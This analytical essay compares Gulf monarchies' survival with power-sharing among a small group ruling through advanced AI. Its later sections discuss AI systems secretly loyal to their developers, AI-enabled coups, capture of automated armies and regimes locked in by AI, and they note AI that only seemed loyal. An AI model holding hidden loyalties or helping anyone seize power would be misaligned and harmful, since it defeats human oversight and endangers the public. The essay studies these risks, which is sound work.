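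If family rule made no difference, the chance that all six Gulf states would be among the eight survivors would be only 1.6 per cent. But this figure depends on how one treats Oman, where Qaboos kept most of his relatives out of power for fifty years, and North Yemen, whose monarchy fell in 1962. Herb left North Yemen out because Egypt sent thousands of troops there, which in his view made it largely a case of revolution by invasion. *Long-Term Monarchical Survival in the Middle East* (Bank, Richter and Sunik, 2013) includes it and reports that many of the ruler's relatives took part in government before the monarchy fell.

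| Cases | Relatives in key offices | Other monarchies | Chance of a contrast this strong by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herb's thirteen | 6 survived, 0 fell | 2 survived, 5 fell | 1.6% |
| Oman moved to the other group | 5 survived, 0 fell | 3 survived, 5 fell | 4.4% |
| Oman moved and North Yemen added | 5 survived, 1 fell | 3 survived, 5 fell | 12% |

North Yemen is an imperfect counterexample, though, because its ruling family was already badly divided. Its ruler, Imam Ahmad, had executed two of his brothers after a failed coup in 1955. Officers overthrew his son in September 1962, a week after Ahmad's death, and the Egyptian troops came afterwards to defend the new republic. The royal princes then fought for years with Saudi money but failed to regain the throne.

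It is also hard to justify leaving out North Yemen because of foreign troops while counting Kuwait, where foreign armies restored the ruling family in 1991.

### Afghanistan from 1963 to 1973

Afghanistan is the nearest thing to an experiment, because the same family governed first with relatives in high office and then without them. Zahir Shah became king in 1933 at 19, and two of his uncles ran the government in turn for the next twenty years. His cousin Mohammed Daoud was prime minister from 1953 to 1963, with Daoud's brother as foreign minister. The family kept the throne throughout this time without oil wealth.

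Daoud resigned in 1963, after a quarrel with Pakistan closed the border and damaged trade. The king replaced him with a commoner. The 1964 constitution then barred members of the royal house from joining political parties and from serving as prime minister, minister, member of parliament or supreme court judge. Many Afghans thought the ban was aimed at Daoud.

On 17 July 1973, while the king was in Italy, Daoud seized Kabul with the help of army officers. He met little resistance and declared a republic with himself as president.

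Daoud abolished the monarchy, whereas a Gulf challenger would have taken the throne for himself. Herb's argument would lead us to expect a difference like this. A Gulf prince who loses a contest for the throne may still get a ministry, which he would lose if the monarchy fell. The constitution had left Daoud with no such post to lose and no lawful way back to power.

But Daoud was dangerous partly because he had held high office for so long. An army career and ten years as prime minister had given him followers among the officers. His case is evidence that taking posts away from a powerful relative is risky, but not that a king should have given him those posts in the first place. The monarchy had other troubles by 1973. A drought had caused famine, governments rarely lasted long, and some officers had come back from training in the Soviet Union with left-wing views.

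Even the date when the family lost power is unclear. The monarchy ended in 1973, but a member of the royal family ruled until communist officers killed him and many of his relatives in April 1978.

King Idris of Libya also shut out his relatives, after one of them murdered his closest adviser in 1954. The men who overthrew him in 1969 were little-known junior officers, not resentful princes. If excluding the family hurt Idris, it was probably because no relative commanded troops who might have resisted the coup.

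### Oil with and without relatives

Apart from North Yemen, all the monarchies in which the ruler's relatives held most of the important posts were rich in oil, so it is hard to tell whether oil or family participation mattered for survival. The next table uses Bank and colleagues' scores for both, and adds Afghanistan as it was after 1964.

| | Relatives held many key posts | Relatives held few or none |
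|---|---|---|
| High oil income | Survived: Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Survived: Oman. Fell: Iran, Iraq, Libya |
| Little or no oil income | Fell: North Yemen | Survived: Jordan, Morocco. Fell: Afghanistan, Egypt |

The top row is the best evidence for Herb's argument. All nine monarchies in that row had oil, but only those without relatives in office fell. The bottom row gives no sign that having relatives in office helps a monarchy without oil, though one country is too few to rule this out.

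Army officers overthrew five of the six monarchies that fell, counting the officers who helped Daoud. Princes who command troops are well placed to prevent this kind of coup, as the division of the Saudi forces suggests. In the sixth, Iran, mass protests and strikes brought down the shah, and filling the cabinet with his relatives might not have helped him much.

Herb cites Iran, Iraq and Libya as evidence against *rentier state theory*, which holds that governments can buy off dissent with oil money. McDuffee reports two of his other objections. Gulf citizens think the oil already belongs to them, so they don't feel they owe loyalty for a share of it. Handing out money also makes enemies of people who notice that others get more.

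The three oil monarchies that fell, in Iran, Iraq and Libya, were less like the Gulf states than they appear in the table. Bank and colleagues wanted to measure oil income per person, but the historical data were too thin, so they used oil's share of government revenue and gave the full score to any state above 40 per cent. By this measure Iran in the 1970s looks much like Kuwait, although Iran had more than 35 million people and Kuwait had little more than a million. And the kings of Iraq and Libya fell before oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974.

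In 2011, the wealthiest rulers acted as if money would help them stay in power. Yom and Gause report that Kuwait announced $3,500 in cash for every citizen and free basic food for a year, while Saudi Arabia committed $130 billion to jobs, pay and development. They suggest that even Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian president who fell that February, might have stayed in power if he had suddenly found $100 billion worth of oil.

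In *Monarchism matters*, Herb (2012) doubted that Saudis were so easily bought, and noted that Libyans rebelled although their country had oil. He thought Arab kings survived the protests because people considered them less bad than the presidents and found their promises of reform easier to believe. This explanation applies to Morocco as much as to Qatar, and it depends little on relatives holding office. Herb also warned that kings would look worse if the new republics succeeded. That has hardly been tested, since the army took power again in Egypt and civil wars broke out in Libya and Yemen.

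Jordan and Morocco are a problem for both explanations, because their monarchies survived without much oil and mostly without relatives in high office. Herb answers that they have been less stable. He cites a 1957 attempt to overthrow Jordan's king and a 1972 attempt by air force pilots to shoot down the plane of Morocco's King Hassan. McDuffee finds this unconvincing because both events were isolated and happened long ago. Yom and Gause add Jordan's 1970 civil war as another close call, but they also include the regional rebellions in Oman in the 1960s.

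Both monarchies have lasted more than fifty years since those crises. A royal family can therefore keep power for a long time without dividing the state among its members, though dividing it may still make the family's rule more secure.

### Social coalitions and foreign patrons

Yom and Gause attribute the survival of the eight Arab monarchies to three factors: alliances with important social groups, income from oil or gas, and a foreign patron. They find at least two of these in every case and consider two enough to explain survival. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and the UAE have all three. Bahrain and Qatar lack broad social alliances, and Jordan and Morocco lack oil and gas income.

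However, their table covers only monarchies that survived, and the rule works badly for some that fell. The shah of Iran had oil and American support. Iraq's monarchy had oil and a close alliance with Britain, and Libya's had oil and hosted British and American bases. All three had two of the factors, so under the rule they should have survived. Their patrons did not send troops when they were needed, which might explain why the monarchies fell, but nobody could have been sure in advance that the troops would not come.

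The explanation based on social alliances also overlaps with Herb's. Yom and Gause list the ruling family as part of the coalition in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Oman. In the UAE, the coalition consists entirely of the seven ruling families. Evidence that broad coalitions protect a monarchy is therefore partly evidence that sharing power among royals protects it.

The dates strengthen the case for foreign protection as an explanation of the families' survival. Officers overthrew the kings of Egypt, Iraq, North Yemen and Libya between 1952 and 1969. Throughout those years Britain protected Bahrain, Qatar and the emirates that later formed the UAE. It protected Kuwait until June 1961, and when Iraq claimed the country a few days after independence, British troops arrived within a week. Of the five Gulf states where the ruler's relatives clearly held the key posts, only Saudi Arabia was independent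 throughout the wave of coups, so we cannot say how well family government would have worked in the other four without British protection.

The Federation of South Arabia is one example of what could happen to a group of ruling families that had neither oil nor protection. Britain had put it together from sheikhdoms and sultanates around Aden, and Yom and Gause describe it as resembling the UAE but without oil. It did not survive Britain's withdrawal in 1967.

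Foreign protection may also leave a ruling family with less support at home. Bahrain's ruling family faced serious riots and protests in the 1950s, and British intervention ended them. Yom and Gause think the family therefore never felt threatened enough to seek support among the Shia majority. In February 2011, well over 100,000 people marched against the government in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens.

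Patrons also have reason to choose rulers who already look secure. According to the Atlantic Council's *How Monarchies End* (2023), US policy has assumed for decades that autocratic allies in the region would last and help keep it stable. If a family's staying power attracts foreign support, finding a patron behind each surviving family does not prove that the patron kept it in power.

### Is it monarchy itself?

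The political scientist Victor Menaldo credits monarchy itself. In *The Middle East and North Africa's Resilient Monarchs* (2012), he used data on the region's countries from 1950 to 2006 and found less political instability under monarchs than under other rulers. His explanation is that a monarchy's political culture helps a ruler make credible promises through constitutions, Islamic principles and informal norms. This would partly solve the commitment problem without requiring princes in the cabinet.

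But as Bank and colleagues point out, Menaldo measured turmoil, not whether the regime survived. A regime can survive even serious turmoil, as Jordan's monarchy did in the civil war of 1970.

Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, sorted the world's autocracies from 1946 to 2009 into six kinds and compared their survival. Their main model uses 3,931 country-years (one country observed for one year).

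| Kind of autocracy | Mean duration in years | Yearly risk of falling, main model | Yearly risk, also allowing for repression and legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling monarchy | 21.6 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral | 11.1 | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| One-party, not communist | 8.4 | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 | 26.7% | 4.1% |

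Many regimes were older than the data or still existed when it ended, so the durations are not full lifespans. The risks are estimates for a typical country in the 1990s without large natural resources. Having such resources made no detectable difference to survival, but the measure was crude, recording only whether a country depended on them.

Kailitz and Stockemer think that monarchies and communist regimes last because members of the elite would lose so much if the regime fell. Aristocrats may fight each other for the throne, but they unite against anyone who wants to abolish it. Herb says much the same about Gulf princes. Kailitz and Stockemer inferred this unity from the kind of regime rather than measuring it, and the monarchies in their data include some without princes in government. They also warn that their results do not apply to small states, mostly those with fewer than 700,000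 people. Bahrain and Qatar were that small for most of the period.

The communist cases show that a regime can last without sharing power. The Soviet Union survived Stalin's purges, in which he killed many of its most senior officials.

### Causes in combination

Bank and colleagues tried not to attribute survival to a single cause. They divided the history of thirteen monarchies between 1945 and 2012 into 39 periods, starting a new one whenever the ruler changed or somebody attempted a coup. The monarchy survived 34 of these periods and fell in the other five.

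They scored each period between 0 and 1 on US military support, oil income, family participation, the ruler's religious or historical claim to rule, and protest. They then used *fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis* to look for combinations of scores that went with survival. This method suits cases in which countries may reach the same result in different ways.

In this study, a condition counts as necessary for survival if it scores at least 0.90, meaning it was almost always present where monarchies survived. Family participation scored 0.76 and oil income 0.67, so neither was necessary. No single condition guaranteed survival either. The typical Gulf combination was high oil income with relatives in office. Jordan and Morocco mostly relied on their kings' religious and historical claims. Oman fitted a third combination, but so did North Yemen in the years before its monarchy fell.

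In the other four monarchies that fell, the ruler's relatives held no important posts. Bank and colleagues therefore advise Gulf rulers to keep their families involved. They warn that rulers who instead relied on religious or historical claims might come to resemble the kings of Iraq and Libya.

On that reasoning, the events since 2015 have made the Al Saud less safe. But the study's scores would barely reflect this, because they record whether relatives hold office, not whether the king could easily dismiss them. Herb's comparison has a similar weakness.

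The 39 periods also vary greatly in length. Oman's forty years under Qaboos count as one period, and so does a single year in Morocco, from 1971 to 1972.

### Kuwait in 1990 and 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The emir and most of his family escaped to Saudi Arabia, but one of his brothers died in the fighting at the palace. Within a week Iraq announced that it had annexed the country. The Al Sabah governed no territory for almost seven months, until a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out at the end of February 1991, and the emir returned in March.

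Dividing the ministries and armed forces among relatives had helped protect the Al Sabah from their own officers and subjects, but it could not protect them from Iraq's army, one of the largest in the world. They returned to power because foreign governments wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and still recognised the emir.

The Al Sabah made their own restoration easier. No prince is known to have agreed to take the throne on Iraq's behalf, and Iraq named a little-known Kuwaiti officer as head of a short-lived puppet government. The family also controlled large state investments abroad, which paid for the government in exile and part of the war. At a meeting in Jeddah in October 1990, opposition leaders supported the family's return, and the crown prince promised to respect the constitution. A public split might have tempted foreign governments to look for other rulers. But without the coalition's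 armies, the Al Sabah would probably have remained in exile permanently, even if they had stayed united.

In their study, Bank and colleagues end one Kuwaiti period in 1990 and begin another the same year, and they count the monarchy as surviving both. They measure US military support by whether a country received more than $10 of military aid per person a year. Kuwait was too rich to need aid, so they give it a zero from 1990 to 2006. They also give Qatar a zero, despite the large American air base there. We can therefore learn very little from their results about whether American protection kept the Gulf families in power.

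### The Iranian attacks of 2026

Iran's attacks on Gulf states in 2026 have again tested foreign protection. On 3 March, debris from an intercepted Iranian drone hit an oil facility in Fujairah, one of the seven emirates, and started a large fire. In October, AGSI still described a stalemate between the United States and Iran and discussed the prospects for a ceasefire.

American bases did not deter Iran from attacking, but all six ruling families were still in power in November. So far, the attacks have cast more doubt on whether the bases can deter an attack than on whether they can prevent a conquest.

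The war shows much less about unity within the families. AGSI reports that the Gulf states have disagreed about how to manage the crisis and whom to align with, but those disagreements are between governments. A prince who blamed his ruler for the war would have good reason to keep quiet until it was over.

Less than a month before the strike on Fujairah, Herb told The Arab Times that the Gulf's political stability did not appear likely to change in the short or medium term. He also said that the weakening of the Iranian regime threatened to destabilize the Gulf. Nothing in the eight months since then has contradicted his first statement, but that is a short time to test it.

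### What 55 years without a fall can prove

No Gulf ruling family has permanently lost its state since 1971. If the UAE's ruling families are counted as one, six families over 55 years make 330 family-years. If each family independently faces the same yearly risk *p* of falling, the chance of no falls is (1 − *p*)^330. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.9 per cent, or roughly 3/330, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk.

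A family with a 0.9 per cent risk of falling each year has a 60 per cent chance of falling within a century. The record is also compatible with a much lower risk, even one close to zero.

| How one counts the record | Falls | Upper bound on the yearly risk | Chance of falling within a century at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate families, 330 years | 0 | 0.9% | 60% |
| Six separate families, with Kuwait in 1990 as a fall | 1 | 1.4% | 76% |
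| One case, 55 years | 0 | 5.3% | more than 99% |

The bottom row is for readers who think the six families are really one case. The families sell the same product, depend largely on the same protector, and help each other. In 2011, the four wealthiest pledged $20 billion to support Bahrain and Oman, according to Yom and Gause. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Middle Eastern Monarchies Survived Arab Spring* (2016) describes the eight Arab monarchies consulting one another and responding to the unrest together.

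An estimate based on past survival can mislead if outside protection ends, as it did in Eastern Europe. By the end of 1988, the communist regimes of Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had together lasted about 240 years without a permanent fall. The same calculation would have put the upper bound on their risk of one at about 1.25 per cent a year. The Soviet army had restored communist rule in Hungary in 1956, much as outside armies later restored the Al Sabah. But the Soviet Union stopped supporting these regimes, and all six lost their monopoly of power within little more than a year.

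The six Gulf monarchies probably count as more than one independent case but fewer than six. A long fall in the oil price would hurt all the families at once, but a quarrel in Kuwait need not spread to Oman.

How remarkable the Gulf monarchies' survival is depends on whether they count as six independent cases or as one. In Kailitz and Stockemer's main model, a typical monarchy has a 3.6 per cent risk of ending each year. At that rate, the chance that six independent monarchies would all last 55 years is less than one in 100,000, so the Gulf families would have to be doing something unusual. A single monarchy would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its survival would not be very surprising. At Kailitz and Stockemer's lower estimate of 1.6 per cent a year, the chances are about 0.5 per cent for all six and 41 per cent for one.

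These figures cover families staying in power for any reason. Fewer than 330 of the family-years involved real power-sharing. Excluding Oman, and Saudi Arabia since 2017, removes about 64 family-years and raises the upper bound to about 1.1 per cent a year.

### The families that are missing

We study the Al Sabah and the Al Thani because they still rule. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Resilience of Monarchy During the Arab Spring* (2012) notes that in the early 1950s the vast majority of Arabs lived under some kind of monarchy. Anyone studying royal survival then would have had many more families to choose from.

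Studying only the families that survived can be misleading. Suppose 20 ruling families each have a 3 per cent chance of falling every year, whatever they do. After 40 years about six will be left. Those six will have ruled for a combined 240 years without a fall, so someone who looked only at them would put the upper bound on the annual risk at about 1.25 per cent, less than half the true figure. The six would also inevitably share some customs, and a historian might conclude that these customs had saved them.

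Herb partly avoids this problem by including monarchies that fell. But he compares states that lasted into the second half of the twentieth century, and some Arabian dynasties had already disappeared by then. Brown also leaves them out, counting Yemen's as the only monarchy lost from the peninsula. The Al Rashid of Hail, in northern Arabia, were once stronger than the Al Saud. Their princes killed one another repeatedly, and the Al Saud conquered them in 1921. In 1925 the Al Saud also took the kingdom of the Hejaz, which included Mecca.

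The Al Rashid might be good evidence for Herb's argument, since they had no ministries to give to disappointed princes. Other ruling families that lost power might be evidence against it. We would need to know which of them shared power, and for most of the sheikhdoms around Aden that would take a lot of archival work.

Even the Al Busaid have kept power only in Oman. Another branch of the family ruled Zanzibar, off the coast of East Africa, until a revolution overthrew its sultan in January 1964, about a month after British protection ended.

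## What carries over to a small group ruling through AI

A Gulf ruler's relatives could bargain with him mainly because they led people he needed, such as soldiers, policemen and officials. In an AI-based oligarchy, machines would do that work, so the members would need another source of leverage over one another to keep sharing power.

### The scenario

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes their reluctance to obey as a crucial check on power throughout history. AI systems that outperformed human experts and could run robots and weapons might replace these people and obey a single leader.

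The paper also warns that AI systems could be secretly loyal to somebody who helped build them, or that a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that existing dictators would no longer need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings if AI carried out their commands.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections but nobody has a job. Candidates therefore compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

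Forethought's earlier *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about how long such a regime could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It presents this as a claim about what is possible, and discusses only briefly whether anyone would do it.

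These writers often mention "a small group" and "a single person" together. That is reasonable if the question is whether democracy would survive, but for the group's members it is the difference between sharing power and being subject to one person's rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* does consider that a coup leader who needed human allies at first could later replace all of them, even the closest, with loyal AI systems. That would resemble Saudi Arabia since 2015 more than the family bargain before it.

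### How near it is

*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when it appeared in April 2025. One sign of progress since then comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

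In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So even a leading AI company still depends on employees who can object or resign, and armies and police forces probably depend on people even more.

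Some writers doubt that the scenario will happen. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats a radical concentration of the economy through AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers the objection that power might stay distributed by default.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they will have more jobless and resentful citizens and will not be able to threaten an AI system into obeying. *AI-Enabled Coups* partly allows for this, since a leader might take power with systems that only seemed loyal and later lose it to them. The history of the Gulf families is relevant if the AI systems do what their owners want and the owners disagree with each other, but we can learn little from it about rulers losing power to the systems themselves.

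### Oil states as a model

Governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes. This is the *resource curse*, and *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that income from AI could have a similar effect. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on this comparison in their 2025 essays, *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that once AI does the work, governments and companies will have little reason to invest in ordinary people. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy’s old bargain*, a commentary on Carvalho's paper, compares oil producers' control of energy with the control that AI powers could have over cognitive labour.

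Kuwait in the 1930s fits the comparison well, since the merchants feared losing their influence over the ruler once an oil company was paying him. The events of 2011 fit it less well, because Gulf rulers who hardly needed taxes still spent enormous sums on their citizens when protesters were overthrowing presidents elsewhere in the region. Herb's point that Gulf citizens regard the oil as already theirs also counts against a simple version of the theory. Rulers may still have reason to pay people whose taxes they don't need, as long as those people can threaten the government.

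AI might remove that threat as well. Oil money can hire soldiers, but they may still refuse to fire on a crowd or decide to follow an ambitious prince. An army of machines that worked as its owners intended would do neither. Any payments to the public would then depend on the rulers' generosity, or on elections like those in Hadshar's scenario, which still decide who holds office, though not who holds power.

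The comparison also leaves out how oil changed relations within the ruling families. Oil wealth gave rulers government departments to hand out to relatives, but they handed them out because they needed help, as Kuwait's ruler did against the merchants. AI could make rulers much richer while removing their need for help. If so, the Gulf's combination of oil wealth and family government is a poor guide to how a small ruling group would share AI wealth.

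Rivals within the group might still seek public support, as Kuwait's princes did when they used parliament against each other. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval when AI has made persuasion cheap. A single elite gains by polarising society as far as it can. If two elites alternate in power, the one in power faces a trade-off, because a polarised society is also easier for its opponent to win back. The model applies to Hadshar's oligarchs, who still have elections to win, but not to rulers who can ignore the majority.

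### Offices when machines do the work

A Saudi prince who had run a ministry for decades was hard to dismiss, partly because its officials and contractors depended on him. King Salman and his son took more than two years to weaken Mohammed bin Nayef's interior ministry before they removed him from it. If AI did the officials' work, the member of the ruling group in charge of a ministry would have little more than permission to instruct the AI, and whoever controlled those permissions could transfer them in an afternoon.

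The members of an AI-based oligarchy could instead divide the things AI runs on, such as data centres, chip factories and power stations. A partner who controlled a third of the computing capacity would have something the others needed. But the princes detained in the Ritz-Carlton also had property, and it did not protect them. A data centre would probably help its owner only if he could defend it, or disable it before somebody took it.

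A better argument for stability is that the partners might be so rich that they would gain little by fighting. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a very wealthy society could make stability more attractive to anyone who values each extra unit of wealth less than the last.

Suppose four partners share a country's income equally, and none of them has any use for more than 10. Each could try to take everything, with an even chance of success and nothing if he fails. If the income is 12, a partner's share is 3, while an even chance at the 10 he can use is worth 5, so he gambles. If the income is 100, his share is 25, which already covers the 10 he can use. The gamble is still worth only 5, so he keeps sharing.

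In the Gulf, more oil money did not by itself change a prince's choice, because it also raised the value of the throne. The example above has a different result because it assumes that a man can have enough. This is plausible for houses and yachts but less so for rank, since only one of the partners could be first, however rich they all became.

### Three armies or one system

Saudi Arabia's princes divided the armed forces among themselves for half a century. Members of an AI-based oligarchy might divide their forces too, or they might share a single AI system. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter.

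Three rulers each receive a third of everything. Any of them can try to take the whole, and if he fails he loses his share. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance, in one ruler's eyes, that one of the other two will make an attempt. Trying is worth *s* to him. Waiting is worth a third, unless another ruler tries and succeeds, in which case he gets nothing. He therefore tries when

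*s* > (1 − *qs*) / 3

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Suspicion needed before a ruler tries |
|---|---|
| 20% | no level is high enough |
| 28% | above 57% |
| 30% | above 33% |
| 40% | none |

If three rulers each have their own forces, one who attacks has to defeat the other two together, so his chance of winning might be 20 per cent. A ruler is better off waiting even if he is certain that another is about to attack, because he and the third ruler will probably defeat the attacker.

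If all three rulers share one AI system, whoever seizes it faces no other army, and his chance of success might be 40 per cent. At those odds, he gains by trying even if he trusts the others completely. If his chance is 30 per cent, peace depends on trust, and it can end if one ruler thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the others will betray him. Each ruler has grounds for suspicion because he knows the others can do the same calculation.

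A ruler with his own force could improve his odds against the other rulers by finding a partner. But the partner might betray him, or refuse for fear of being the next victim, as in the coalition game. With a shared system he needs no partner, so neither obstacle protects the other rulers.

The obvious remedy is to require more than one person's approval. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes rules that include joint approval by several senior officials and a command structure in which no individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules are meant for democracies, and an oligarchy might find joint approval harder to use.

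If any two of the three rulers could command the AI system, two could use it to expel the third. The weaker of the two might refuse for fear of being expelled next. But if the system then required both remaining rulers to approve every order, neither could expel the other. They would have little to fear from expelling the third, so a rule that reliably protects the last two could make the first expulsion more likely.

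Requiring all three to approve would prevent this, but would also let any one of them block every decision. If one fell ill or refused to cooperate, the others would have a strong reason to bypass the rule. They would need a trusted engineer to do it, and he might prefer to take control himself. British officers were in a somewhat similar position in Oman in 1970, when the sultan depended on an army they commanded.

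Rulers who each controlled a separate AI force might restrain one another better than princes with their own armies did. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the outcome of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore succeed when most soldiers oppose it but do not know that most others do too. A force of reliable machines would not change sides because of a rumour, so other rulers would find its owner's threat to resist easier to believe.

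Three forces might be separate in name only, though. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that if one company's AI designed most military systems, they might share weaknesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyber-attack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it as well as disable it. If three rulers had equal forces and one captured another's intact, he would be twice as strong as the remaining ruler, whereas in an ordinary battle he would have lost part of his own army.

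Progress in AI could also upset the balance of power quickly. A Saudi prince needed years to build up the National Guard, but *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Each of the three rulers would then have reason to fear falling behind, and the one in front would have reason to act before the others caught up.

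### Losers and relatives

Deposed Gulf rulers mostly went into comfortable exile, and some eventually came home. AI could make this kind of mercy easier. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime with uncontested economic dominance could easily afford enough surveillance to stop anyone else from becoming a threat. The winner could watch a defeated partner closely and let him keep a fortune that would be trivial by the standards of the time.

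He would also have fewer reasons to be merciful. A Gulf ruler who killed his brother would have had to face their mother, their cousins and tribes related to them by marriage, and he needed many of these people, whereas a ruler served by machines would need none of them. An exile who kept access to powerful AI might be far more dangerous than Saqr of Sharjah was with his small band of armed men, so the winner might not risk letting a rival go into exile.

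The people likely to control advanced AI are mostly unrelated executives and officials. They have no shared family name that gives each of them a claim to rule, and if one replaced the others, the regime could continue without any of their relatives. Kinship did not always protect Gulf princes, who have imprisoned and occasionally killed one another. But it gave defeated princes some value to the winner as allies, in-laws and possible successors, while a defeated business partner might have none.

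Partners who expected to deal with one another for a very long time could still develop something like a family's interest in the future. Medical advances could eliminate ageing, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. A ruler who would gain 30 by cheating now but lose 5 in every later year should keep his word if he expects to be around for centuries.

That calculation assumes the agreement would otherwise last. If there were a 20 per cent chance each year that some new technology would destroy it, it would last about five more years on average. Cheating would then gain the ruler 30 and lose him about 25, so he would cheat. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if AI speeds up technological and political change, people could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Longer lives would give rulers more reason to keep an agreement, while faster change would give them less, and it is hard to say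 which would matter more.

### Rulers who do not die

*AGI and Lock-in* lists ageing and death among the reasons past regimes changed. A new leader may want different things from the old one. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't have to age, and keeping copies in several places would protect them from accidents.

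An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power in other ways before old age ends their rule. The effect would probably be larger in the Gulf, where palace coups have become rare and most reigns now end with the ruler's death.

Ending natural deaths would remove one of the main disturbances to a group that shares power. In the coalition game, all fifteen nearly equal partners could remain as long as their relative power stayed the same.

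A young heir is patient because he expects to inherit. If his father will never die, waiting brings him nothing, so almost any chance of success makes a coup worthwhile. Giving him a post worth half as much as the throne would help, but he would still gain from a coup that had a more than 50% chance of succeeding.

A ruler who expected to live indefinitely could avoid this problem by not naming an heir, but he would still have partners who wanted his place. If leaders didn't die, those who lost a contest for the leadership could not look forward to the next succession, as the princes Herb describes could. An oligarchy would have to give them something else to hope for, such as fixed terms for its leader. That would raise the commitment problem again, because members would have to believe that he would step down when his term ended.

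AI might let a ruler keep some control after his death. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that AI systems could store a detailed record of a person's values and apply them to situations that person never foresaw. If King Abdullah had left a loyal AI system in command of the National Guard, Salman might have had to keep Muqrin, Abdullah's choice, as his heir. But the living princes would have had strong reasons to destroy or alter the system, and years to prepare before Abdullah died.

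### Agreements that AI enforces

Gulf princes never had a neutral judge who could force a king to keep his promises. Britain sometimes decided who ruled, but for its own reasons, and the compromise that the UAE's rulers imposed in Sharjah lasted only three years.

AI might fill this gap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They call this speculative, but it would solve the commitment problem if it worked. For example, the Saudi princes could have relied much more on the promise they received in 2017 if an AI system had controlled the army and would obey only a king who kept that promise.

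Hadshar raised the same possibility with Qureshi, mainly as a danger. She imagined several powers permanently dividing the world's resources among themselves, with AI enforcing the deal. She said it was unclear whether this would be technologically possible.

The partners would have to trust the system to enforce their agreement. Each would worry that another had given it a secret loyalty, and *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that such loyalties will be very hard to detect, especially for inspectors with weaker AI than the developer's. If one partner's company had built the system, the others might be no better protected than the Saudi princes were by King Salman's word.

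The group's members would also have to sign a power-sharing agreement before they knew what they were giving up. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes this problem for agreements about advanced AI in general. The prospect of radical change makes an early agreement more valuable but also harder to reach, because nobody knows what the change will bring. A partner who expects to gain an advantage from the change has good reason to delay.

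*AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could become more stable gradually, starting with safeguards meant to last a few decades. That might work for a regime with one settled purpose. If rivals shared power, the early period would be dangerous, because a partner who expected the safeguards to become unbreakable would have to seize power before that happened or give up on it permanently.

The work's argument about rebellion has a similar limit. Many coups and revolutions succeed because soldiers or other essential supporters join in or stand aside. According to the work, this would no longer happen if AI aligned with the institution's goal did their jobs. But the members of an oligarchy may disagree about what that goal is. AI that never rebels could protect the regime from its subjects, but the leaders could still fight over who gives the AI its instructions.

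A foreign patron might also matter less, or disappear. Rulers with capable AI forces would need British or American troops less. Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that a single power might come to dominate the world, leaving no rival to conquer it or show its people a better system. This would help the regime survive, but its members would have nobody outside who could shelter a defeated partner, recognise his successor or press both sides to settle.

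### Who can see what

AI could make the small power grabs in Svolik's model even harder for a ruler's allies to notice. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that building up a military force has always taken many people and a long time, which made it hard to hide. With automated research and production, fewer people would witness the buildup.

The same technology could keep the partners better informed. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies log how people use their systems, let outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with many people. The partners could use similar logs to check rumours of cheating, much as a ruling family might use a council.

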